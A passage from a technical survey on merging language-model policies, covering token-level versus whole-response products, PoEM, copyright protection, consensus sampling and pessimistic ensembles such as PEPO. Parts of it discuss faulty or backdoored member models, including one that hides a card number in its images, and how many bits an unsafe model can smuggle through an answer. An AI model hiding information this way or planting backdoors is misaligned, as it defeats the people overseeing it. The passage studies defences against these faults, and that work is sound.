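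Token-level rules favour partial responses that all the combined policies make likely, even when the policies would continue them in incompatible ways. Two policies might both begin their answer to a risky question with "Sure", but one would go on to give instructions and the other to suggest something safer. The combined model would then open with "Sure" too often, and the conflict between the policies would only appear in the later tokens. The rejection method of Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of complete responses.

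Control theorists had the same problem when they combined value functions, which give the total reward obtainable from each state onwards. For a language model, the state is the prefix. In 2009 Emanuel Todorov showed that, for a class of control problems with KL-type costs, the exponentials of the values add up exactly, which corresponds to the optimistic reward. Plain averages of values have no such rule, but in 2018 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues averaged the value functions of robot policies and proved that the average overestimates the value of the averaged reward by an amount that depends on how much the policies diverge later. In the two-token example, each policy's value after "a" is $\log 5$, or 1.61, and so is their average. The true value for the mean reward is $\log 3$, or 1.10, so the average overestimates it by exactly $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51.

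### The gap in language models

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared the whole-response product with the token-level product on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They looked for completions that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 generated completions with each product. The token-level product gave too much weight to "a great guy", since "a" is a plausible next word after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they measured how probable each completion was after "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-response scores and 0.09 with the token-level scores, the latter not distinguishable from zero. The test used one pair of prompts on one old model, so it shows that the gap between the two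 products can be large, but not how large it usually is.

The same researchers reduced the gap with sequential Monte Carlo, which uses the token-level rule to extend several partial responses in parallel. The algorithm multiplies each one's weight by the agreement factor that the rule alone discards. When the weights become too uneven, it resamples the partial responses in proportion to their weights, duplicating those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. In the two-token example, a partial response starting with "a" would lose 40% of its weight at the second token. With enough partial responses, the output approaches the whole-response distribution.

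Chan and colleagues tested this on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, combining each model with itself under two different prompts. On a word-sorting task, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 26.2% both with its better prompt and with the token-level product. Using ten partial responses raised the product's score to 28.5%. Better sampling was associated with higher accuracy for the product and the minimum on most tasks, but combining gave no gain on multiple-choice questions. A mixture can't benefit in this way because its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies.

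Better sampling takes longer. On one task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own took 0.33 seconds per answer, compared with 1.9 seconds with the token-level rule and 4.6 seconds with ten partial responses. Models with different tokenizers have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

Results for members that differ only in their prompts are weak evidence about policies trained on different rewards, for which Hamidieh and colleagues found that the token-level gap mattered much less. They combined two, four or eight policies, drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts, and reweighted the responses by the agreement factors to approximate the whole-response product. The KL divergence between the token-level and whole-response versions ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 for responses of up to 96 tokens, but reweighting changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations.

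They also compared both versions with a policy trained directly on the combined reward. The whole-response product was further from that policy in all six settings, and the difference was significant in five. If all the policies had reached their optimum, the whole-response product would have matched the trained policy exactly, so incomplete training must have mattered more in these models than the token-level rule. The reweighted estimates are noisy. In the worst setting, the 64 responses provided only about as much information as seven. The rewards also measured properties that build up over a whole text, such as formality and noun density, so policies trained on them probably rarely reach a point where only incompatible continuations remain.

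### Experiments from 2024

Early comparisons with retraining used models that are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest case, one trained policy combined with its reference policy. They trained a summarization model with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and combined its logits with the reference model's to approximate models trained with penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They then trained a separate model at each penalty and had a larger language model judge the summaries for 1,000 prompts. The combined and retrained models had similar win rates, even at penalties weaker than the original, where the combination extrapolates beyond the trained policy. In both cases, the original penalty proved too strong. But when they amplified a chat model's training tenfold, its text began to lose coherence.

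Shi and colleagues combined policies trained for different goals. Their formulas for other penalties come from one general form, in which the penalty is the reference policy's average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The usual KL penalty has $f(u) = u \log u$. For the optimal policy, the reward then equals

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

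The derivative $f'$ therefore turns a policy back into its reward. To combine several policies, one converts each into a reward, averages the rewards and converts the result back:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, (f')^{-1}\!\left(\sum_i w_i\, f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) - Z(x)\right)$$

For the usual penalty, $f'$ is a logarithm plus one, and the formula gives the ordinary product.

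The method needs $f'$ to rise continuously, so that each probability corresponds to one reward, and to have no finite value at zero. The second condition makes $f$ a barrier function and rules out total variation and chi-squared distance. Shi and colleagues proved that without a barrier, any method that uses only the policies can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

Their example has four responses and no KL penalty. One reward gives the first response 1 and the second −1, and the other reward does the reverse. Of the remaining two responses, one gets 0.5 from both rewards and the other gets 0 from both. The optimal policy for each reward always picks the response that scores 1 under that reward, regardless of which remaining response scores 0.5. The two policies therefore contain no information about which response is the good compromise, and no way of merging them can recover it.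 This matters in practice because some reinforcement learning runs use no KL penalty, as Hamidieh and colleagues note.

To avoid computing $Z(x)$, Shi and colleagues changed the goal from sampling to search. They looked for the response that is most probable under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They proved that the response that maximizes the formula without $Z(x)$ solves this problem for some threshold. In practice they searched one token at a time, which they acknowledged could make the results worse.

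They also bounded the effect of incomplete training. Suppose each policy's log-probability for any complete response is within $L$ of the optimal policy's, and the KL divergence from the reference policy to each trained or optimal policy is at most $C$. The combined policy's KL divergence from the optimum is then at most $2e^C L$. This bound is too loose to reassure a developer, since an error of 0.01 per token over 300 tokens gives $L = 3$, and with $C = 3$ the limit is about 120.

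The experiments mostly used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. For summaries, the researchers trained one policy for quality and another for faithfulness to the source, then combined them at eleven weightings. The combinations generally scored higher than models retrained on the weighted rewards. The two methods would have scored the same if all the policies had been exactly optimal, so the retrained models had presumably not reached their optimum. For an assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and humorous, combining policies beat averaging the models' parameters on every pair of goals, and by 12.8% overall when all three goals counted equally. Retraining did better than combining at balancing harmlessness against humour.

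Shi and colleagues also tested four penalties on a safety dataset, and the results were again generally better than those of weight averaging. For one of the four, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, their code used the ordinary product to avoid numerical problems, so the experiment did not fully test the general theory.

Their largest test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality.

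| Model, or weights for coding, safety and general quality | Coding | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 |

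All three combinations beat every member at reasoning, and the one that gave the coding model a weight of 0.75 also beat that model at coding. But the combination with nearly equal weights was worse at coding than every member. The equality doesn't predict these results, because models of different sizes don't share a reference policy and the coding model was trained on examples rather than a reward.

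These experiments measured rewards and benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues noted that their search method doesn't produce a distribution to sample from, so they could not measure how far the combined model had moved from the reference policy. Two models that behave differently can earn the same reward, so a match in reward alone doesn't show that combining policies reproduces the result of training.

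### Predicting the outcome of a training run

In September 2026, Hamidieh and colleagues tested this more directly with PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing). The method uses policies already trained on different rewards to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce on a new reward. The researchers then ran the training and compared the resulting policy with the prediction.

Most of their policies started from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train 20 policies on simple text statistics such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length. They trained another 20 on the same statistics with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of responses. Further sets used learned reward models and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

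PoEM describes each policy by its log-ratio, $\phi_i(x,y) = \log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the policy's own implied reward divided by $\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the developer doesn't know how the new reward relates to the old ones, PoEM finds the weights by regression:

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the new reward.
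2. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the log-ratios, which removes the arbitrary constants.
3. Find the weights $\alpha_i$ for which $\beta \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ best predicts the scores, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Generate text one token at a time from $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, rescaled at each step.

About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts. The regression can also use the original rewards instead of the log-ratios. The researchers compare their approach to successor features, an older reinforcement learning method that expresses a new task's reward as a weighted sum of fixed features.

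The composition strength $\gamma$ would be 1 if training followed the theory. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt, and DPO records only which response won. Both therefore move a policy about equally far from the reference, whatever the size of its reward. Averaging several policies that moved in unrelated directions partly cancels their movements, so the combination stays too close to the reference. Hamidieh and colleagues correct for this with

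$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i |\alpha_i|\, G_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, G_{ij}}}$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the inner product of two policies' centred log-ratios over a set of the reference policy's responses, and the sizes of the weights sum to one. For $k$ unrelated policies of equal size and weight, this gives $\gamma = \sqrt{k}$. In three of their combinations, with two, four and eight rewards, $\gamma$ was 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00. For whole responses, multiplying by $\gamma$ is the same as dividing $\beta$ by it. The PPO runs kept the scale of the rewards and needed no correction.

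To judge the predictions, the researchers measured how much of the trained policy's reward gain the combination achieved. A reward error of 0 means the combination matched the gain, and an error of 1 means it was as far off as the reference policy. They also measured the KL divergence from the trained policy to the combination, as a fraction of the divergence to the reference policy. The table gives medians.

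| How the members were trained | Combined rewards tested | Reward error, known weights | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, second training run | Relative KL, known weights | Closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text statistics | 32 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, text statistics | 32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | not run | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
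| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | not run | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Repeating a training run with a different random seed changes the result, so a second run shows how accurate a prediction could reasonably be. The GRPO comparison covered nine of the 32 rewards. PoEM and the second run had the same median error on those nine, though the second run had the smaller error on six.

The combinations also reproduced trade-offs between goals. The researchers trained two policies on mathematics problems, one for correct answers and one for short responses, and combined them to predict policies trained on three mixtures of these goals. PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of those policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The better of the two original policies could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens.

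The equality fails most clearly for the DPO policies. Their combinations earned nearly the same reward as the trained policy, but most were no closer to that policy than the untrained reference was. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that policies trained on fixed responses may be unable to reproduce the target's behaviour even when they reach its reward. The GRPO result also has a weakness, because using only the member with the largest weight gave about the same reward error as the full combination.

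### Rewards outside the original set

The equality applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of the old ones. PoEM can still work for other rewards because the trained policies differ in fewer ways than their rewards do. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which counts the directions needed to describe a set of measurements and gives less weight to minor ones. For the 20 GRPO policies, the log-ratios had only about half the effective rank of the rewards, even though the changes to the networks' parameters were almost unrelated to one another.

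In another set of ten policies, each trained on a different public reward model, the researchers tried to reconstruct each policy from the other nine. The other log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the omitted policy's log-ratio, while the other rewards explained only 50% of the variation in its reward. One possible reason is that training can easily amplify only a few directions in the reference model. The gap narrowed when the researchers used responses from the trained policies instead of the reference policy.

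To estimate in advance whether a prediction will work, PoEM computes a coverage score, the share of variation in the new reward that the fitted combination explains on prompts left out of the regression:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\sum \big(\tilde r - \beta \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde\phi_i\big)^2}{\sum \tilde r^2}$$

The tildes mark values with the prompt's average subtracted. For the text statistics, the researchers counted a reward as covered if it scored above 0.3. For the ten reward models, they used a variant of the measure on which no reward reached 0.3, so they split the rewards at the median. They then predicted each policy from the others in its set.

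| Training of the members | Share of reward gain achieved, covered rewards | Share of reward gain achieved, other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text statistics | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| DPO, text statistics | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PPO, ten reward models | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions achieved less than half the reward gain and ended no closer to the trained policy than the reference was, compared with 15 of the other 27. Raising $\gamma$ could not fix the predictions for poorly covered rewards, because it only moves them further in directions the members already have. Coverage scores are also hard to compare between sets. Four policies trained on similar reward models all had coverage below 0.12, yet PoEM achieved 56 to 83% of their reward gains.

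PoEM's best result came from predicting the effect of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Using policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family, it matched the full reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. With nine policies trained on reward models from other developers, it achieved 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from sampling 16 responses and keeping the best. The smaller models from the same family learned from the same preference data as the large one and may well share its mistakes, so matching its reward doesn't show that the result is good by any independent standard.

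All this evidence comes from small models and fairly short training runs. The researchers didn't test whether policies trained on different sets of prompts can predict training on a new set.

Coverage can also miss a risk of over-optimization, because it is an average over sampled responses. Suppose the new reward gives a very high score to a rare kind of bad response that doesn't appear in the samples. The coverage score doesn't change, but reinforcement learning on the new reward may find that response and produce it constantly. Hamidieh and colleagues proved that if the fitted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the new one for every possible response, apart from a constant for each prompt, then the whole-response product has a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/2\beta^2$ from the optimal policy, which is 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. A high coverage score doesn't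 guarantee that this condition holds.

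## What each rule guarantees when a member is faulty

A developer may believe that some of the policies are safe without knowing which ones. Let $U$ be a set of unsafe responses to a prompt $x$, such as every program with a hidden security hole, and let $\pi(U \mid x)$ be the total probability that a policy $\pi$ assigns to those responses. For each merging rule, we can bound the probability that the merged policy produces a response in $U$, even if nobody can recognize an unsafe response.

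### Limits for merged policies

The mixture passes on the weighted average, $\sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(U \mid x)$, so a bad member contributes its full share.

For the minimum, each response in $U$ gets no more than the safest member gives it, before rescaling. Summing over $U$ and dividing by the overlap gives

$$\pi_{\min}(U \mid x) = \frac{1}{\Delta(x)} \sum_{y \in U} \min_i \pi_i(y \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{\min_i \pi_i(U \mid x)}{\Delta(x)}$$

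The limit for the product follows from Hölder's inequality, by which a sum of geometric means never exceeds the geometric mean of the sums:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{prod}}(U \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_i \pi_i(U \mid x)^{w_i}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

Suppose two equally weighted members give $U$ probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, and their overlap is 0.4. The minimum gives $U$ at most 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.0224. The product's normalizer is at least the overlap, because a geometric mean is never below the minimum, so the product gives $U$ at most 0.0224/0.4, or 0.056. The last column of the table adds three more members that give $U$ a probability of 0.5 and keeps the overlap at 0.4.

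| Rule | Two members, one safe | Five members, one safe |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Product | at most 0.056 | at most 0.36 |
| Minimum | at most 0.0025 | at most 0.0025 |

The product of the policies protects less as more faulty members are added, because the safe member's share of the weight shrinks. Training on the mean reward has the same weakness, because it produces the same policy when training is exact.

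A mixture is never riskier than its worst member, but the minimum and the product can be if their members disagree about good responses. Suppose two policies each give the same unsafe response with probability 0.1, and each gives a safe response that the other never gives with probability 0.9. The unsafe response is the only one they share, so the minimum and the product both produce it every time, while the mixture produces it a tenth of the time.

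Overlap is likely to be low for long responses. If the product's normalizer is 0.99 at every token, the normalizer for a whole 300-token response is about 0.05, and the overlap can't exceed that. When the overlap is this low, declining to answer or asking someone trustworthy is safer.

### Copyright

Vyas and colleagues used these limits to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. They split the data in two so that each work appeared in only one half, and trained a model on each half. For any given work, one model was trained without it and is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. That model is the safe member, which can differ from work to work.

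"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" calls a model $k$-near access-free if, for every work, it diverges by at most $k$ bits from a model that never saw the work. Under the paper's strictest measure of divergence, this means no response is more than $2^k$ times as likely as it is under the model that never saw the work. The minimum achieves $k = -\log_2 \Delta(x)$, which is the limit above in another form. If a work can appear in up to $m$ training examples, splitting the data into $m+1$ parts and training one model on each ensures that at least one model has not seen it.

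Their method works even when both models are faulty, provided the faults differ. In their example, one model reproduces one work half the time, the other reproduces a different work half the time, and the two are otherwise identical. Each work has zero probability under one of the models, so sampling from the minimum or product of their probabilities never produces either work.

The experiments applied both rules token by token to language models with 125 and 350 million parameters. The merged models predicted text slightly better than their members did. For the larger pair, the minimum's limit loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token, so over 100 tokens the limit is about seven million times the safe member's probability. The limit is still useful for a verbatim copy of 100 tokens, because a model that never saw the text assigns it a probability far below one in seven million. But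 if $U$ is a broad class such as bad medical advice, and the safe member gives it a probability of 0.001, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless.

Vyas and colleagues used a rejection method instead in an experiment on images. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard dataset and trained one model on all the data and one on each half. They generated images from the full model and rejected any that were more than $2^{500}$ times as likely under it as under either of the other two. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

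The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy it and still let a user extract training data word for word, with a fixed series of prompts that each recover $k$ bits. It also proves that a single prompt containing only a work's unprotected ideas can be enough for a specially constructed training algorithm. Cohen adds that the method may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

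### Asking for help

The factor of one over the overlap comes from rescaling the minimum to sum to one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid it by using the missing probability to ask for help. Their program imitates a person, the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to them. It has many candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it watches. At each step it does the following:

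1. Rank the models by probability, and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for it and all the models ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Ask the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose the true demonstrator is among the remaining models and would choose an unsafe action with probability 0.001. If the overlap is 0.4, the program acts alone 40% of the time, and the probability that it acts alone and chooses an unsafe action is at most 0.001. The demonstrator makes the other 60% of the decisions, which adds 0.0006. The total is at most 0.0016, however bad the other models are.

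Each answer provides data, so the program asks less and less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model, whose initial probability is $w$, has a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$ of remaining among the candidates at every step. If it does, events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely over many steps, though the bound they proved tightens slowly.

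They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The program had about half a million candidate models and took 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client left. The theory doesn't explain this low number, because at the setting they used, $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, their upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is more than $10^{42}$.

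The method also requires the true demonstrator to be one of the candidate models, and $\alpha$ to be well below that model's initial probability, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They hope a close approximation would be enough but have not proved it.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues let the system abstain instead. The general form of their algorithm takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the developer assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round it does the following:

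1. Pick a model at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives this response, and average the $s$ lowest.
3. Accept the response with probability equal to this average divided by the average over all $k$ models.

If it rejects $R$ responses, it gives no answer. The chance of drawing a response is the average of all $k$ probabilities, which cancels the divisor in step 3. Each round therefore outputs a response with probability exactly equal to the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities. Summed over $U$, this is never more than the average risk of the $s$ safest models. Over $R$ rounds,

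$$\Pr[\text{unsafe answer}] \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \pi_{(i)}(U \mid x), \qquad \Pr[\text{no answer}] = (1 - A)^R$$

where $\pi_{(i)}(U \mid x)$ is the $i$-th lowest risk among the models and $A$ is the probability of accepting a response in any one round. When $s = 1$, $A$ is the overlap.

In the two-member example, with $s = 1$ and an overlap of 0.4, a single round gives no answer 60% of the time and an unsafe answer at most 0.1% of the time. With five rounds, these figures become 8% and 0.23%. The answers follow the same distribution for any number of rounds $R$, so abstaining makes unsafe answers rarer per prompt without making the average answer safer. In the earlier example, where the two policies overlapped only on an unsafe response, one round would give no answer 90% of the time, and every answer would be unsafe.

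Setting $s = 1$ gives the strongest protection, but one malicious model can then block every answer by assigning a tiny probability to anything the others would produce. A larger $s$ prevents this if most of the models are safe and overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, or about 12% after twenty rounds. With twenty rounds, the risk could be up to 20 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

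The algorithm also limits how much hidden information an answer can carry. Its output is equivalent to drawing $R$ responses from the safe models and letting the unsafe ones choose which to return, if any. That choice conveys at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer, but a user can accumulate them over many calls.

In the main experiment, two of the three sources produced ordinary images and the third invisibly encoded a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would give an image with the number a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned such an image. With one, two, three and four rounds, it gave no answer to 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% of the prompts, while the formula predicts roughly 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%.

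The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the test avoided the method's main difficulty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect more overlap in yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

A month after consensus sampling first appeared, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposed a version that always answers. After $R$ rejections, it keeps up to $s$ of the rejected responses that were most likely to be accepted. For each of these, it adds up the $k - s$ highest model probabilities, and it returns the response with the largest sum. Its risk limit has an extra term, $(1-A)^R$ times the chance that this fallback response is unsafe.

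The paper treats this term as negligible, but its main bound also assumes that $R$ is no larger than the number of models. With five models and $A = 0.1$, the algorithm would still reach the fallback 59% of the time. If $R$ is no larger than $s$, the fallback considers every rejected response. If a faulty model puts nearly all its probability on one unsafe response and that response was drawn, the fallback will then usually select it, because no safe model gives any one long response a comparable probability. The paper reports better robustness than consensus sampling in its experiments, but its proof guarantees little when overlap is low.

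### What the cautious rewards need

According to Coste and colleagues, for the worst-case reward to work when combining reward estimates, at least one member must not overestimate the true reward. This can be a different member for each response, provided the members' scores share a zero point. The worst-case reward is then never above the true reward.

Call any reward with this property $r^-$, and the true reward $r^*$. Let $J^-$ and $J^*$ be the training objectives that use them, with the same KL penalty, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes $J^-$. For any other policy $\pi$,

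$$J^*(\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J^*(\pi) - J^-(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J^*(\pi) - J^-(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y) - r^-(x,y)\big]$$

The first step holds because $r^-$ never exceeds $r^*$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $J^-$. In the last step, the KL penalties cancel. The trained policy can therefore fall short of another policy by at most the amount that $r^-$ underestimates the reward of the other policy's responses. Errors on responses that the other policy never gives don't matter, as long as they are underestimates.

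Meeting the condition isn't enough to prevent over-optimization, though Coste and colleagues conclude that it is. Suppose response A has a true reward of 5 and a worst-case estimate of 1, while response B has 2 for both. Even if no member overestimates either response, training moves the policy from A to B because B has the higher worst-case estimate, and the true reward falls from 5 to 2. To prevent this, the developer also needs at least one good response that no member badly underestimates.

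The condition is hard to meet for every response. If each of five members overestimates half of all responses, independently of the others, all five overestimate about 3% of them. A search through 1,000 responses would find about 31 that all five overestimate, and training favours responses with high scores.

A lower confidence bound has the same guarantee if it really is a lower bound. This is the principle of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) shows that a valid measure of uncertainty is enough for such a guarantee, and proves that the approach is nearly optimal when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features.

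Pessimism also reduces the data required. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that methods that use their estimates unadjusted need data on everything any policy might do, while pessimistic methods can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. But a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered actions even when they might be very good, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

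Similar results exist for best-of-$n$ sampling. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that when the response with the highest lower bound on reward is chosen, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and the data need to cover only what the best policy would do. The lower bound is exact only in the limit of unlimited data.

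*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a linear model in which the learned reward has the correct weights on the features that matter but also rewards irrelevant ones. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses improves the true reward of the chosen response by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The penalty must match the size of the spurious part of the reward, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

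An ensemble doesn't automatically give a valid lower bound on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed around the ensemble's mean, with a standard deviation equal to that of the members, $\sigma$. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts $0.5\sigma^2$ from the mean. The result is below the true reward 84% of the time when $\sigma = 2$, but only 54% of the time when $\sigma = 0.2$. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ instead would be equally reliable at every level of disagreement. Hahami and colleagues recommend setting the variance penalty based on the KL penalty, but its reliability would still depend on $\sigma$.

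### The minimum over preference-trained policies

The two routes meet in PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), a method that Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. It splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains a policy $\pi_\ell$ on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. It then takes the lowest of the policies' implied rewards:

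$$r^-(x,y) = \beta \min_\ell \left( \log \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \zeta_\ell(x) \right)$$

The offset $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is policy $\ell$'s average log-ratio on the other policies' training responses to the same prompt, and it gives the implied rewards a common zero. The optimal policy for this worst-case reward is proportional to the minimum of the rescaled policies, $\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$. PEPO can therefore sample from it by rejection without training a reward model or another policy.

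Barla and colleagues proved that, with enough members, the worst-case reward is pessimistic with high probability. PEPO's shortfall against any target policy $\pi^*$ then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

measures how well the data cover the target. If the target always gives one response, and that response makes up a tenth of the data, $C^*$ is 10. Ordinary DPO depends on the worst value of this measure over all policies, so a single rare response can make its guarantee useless.

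The proof treats every possible response separately, assuming that data about one response gives no information about another. It requires at least $3.5 \log(|X||A|^2/\delta)$ members, where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is more than 7,000 members. The experiments used two to four, because each extra member leaves less data for the others.

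In those experiments, Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. They used a public preference dataset whose responses came from other models, and had a 70-billion-parameter model compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when it had enough members. PEPO also beat two other cautious versions of DPO, whose guarantees depend on the developer knowing which policy produced the data.

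| Starting model | PEPO, token by token | DPO with a chi-squared penalty | DPO with added imitation of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures come from each method's best epoch and one random seed. They support using the minimum of policies, but not the proof, because the researchers generated the responses with a token-level version of the minimum. The researchers argue that this version is even more pessimistic and keeps the guarantee, but they assume that the token-level minimum is the exact optimum for a token-level worst-case reward, which is false in general. In the earlier two-token example, that reward is the same for all four responses, so the optimum is uniform, but the token-level minimum starts with "a" 83% of the time.

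Sampling complete responses became impractical as training continued. As the policies diverged, the acceptance rate fell towards zero and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating one model took about 80 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version on the same type of processor. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could return "I do not know" when sampling fails, which would make it resemble consensus sampling.

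They also tried replacing the minimum with the mean probability minus $\eta$ standard deviations. The guarantee needs $\eta = \sqrt{L-1}$, which keeps the result at or below the minimum, but they found that 0.1 worked better. At that setting the rule is close to a mixture. It accepted about 80% of responses and had a higher win rate than the token-level minimum after one epoch, so the best-scoring version also gave the least protection against a faulty member.

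### Weight averaging and shared faults

Weight averaging has no comparable limit, because the members' probabilities don't determine what the averaged network will do. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ gives an unsafe response with probability $1/(1 + e^{\theta^2})$. Members with $\theta = 3$ and $\theta = -3$ are each unsafe about 0.01% of the time, but their average, with $\theta = 0$, is unsafe half the time. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay closer together than this. If their logits change almost linearly between them, weight averaging approximates the token-level product and should protect about as well, but this near-linearity isn't guaranteed.

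Distillation with one teacher per prompt doesn't protect against a faulty teacher either, because the student learns to copy that teacher on every prompt assigned to it.

No rule helps when every member has the same fault. If all the policies are identical, every rule for merging them returns that policy. If five reward models all overrate long answers by two points, the worst-case reward also overrates them by two points, and the error adds nothing to the variance between the models. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreak prompts, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than $k - s$ of the models, while the same jailbreak prompt often works on many.

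Developers can make shared faults less likely by using different data, methods or teams for each member, but members that differ more tend to overlap less. Kalai and colleagues suggest training capable models to stay close to one small model that is unlikely to hide anything in its responses. This would increase overlap, but any fault in the small model could spread to all the others.

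## Arguments from social choice when people want different things

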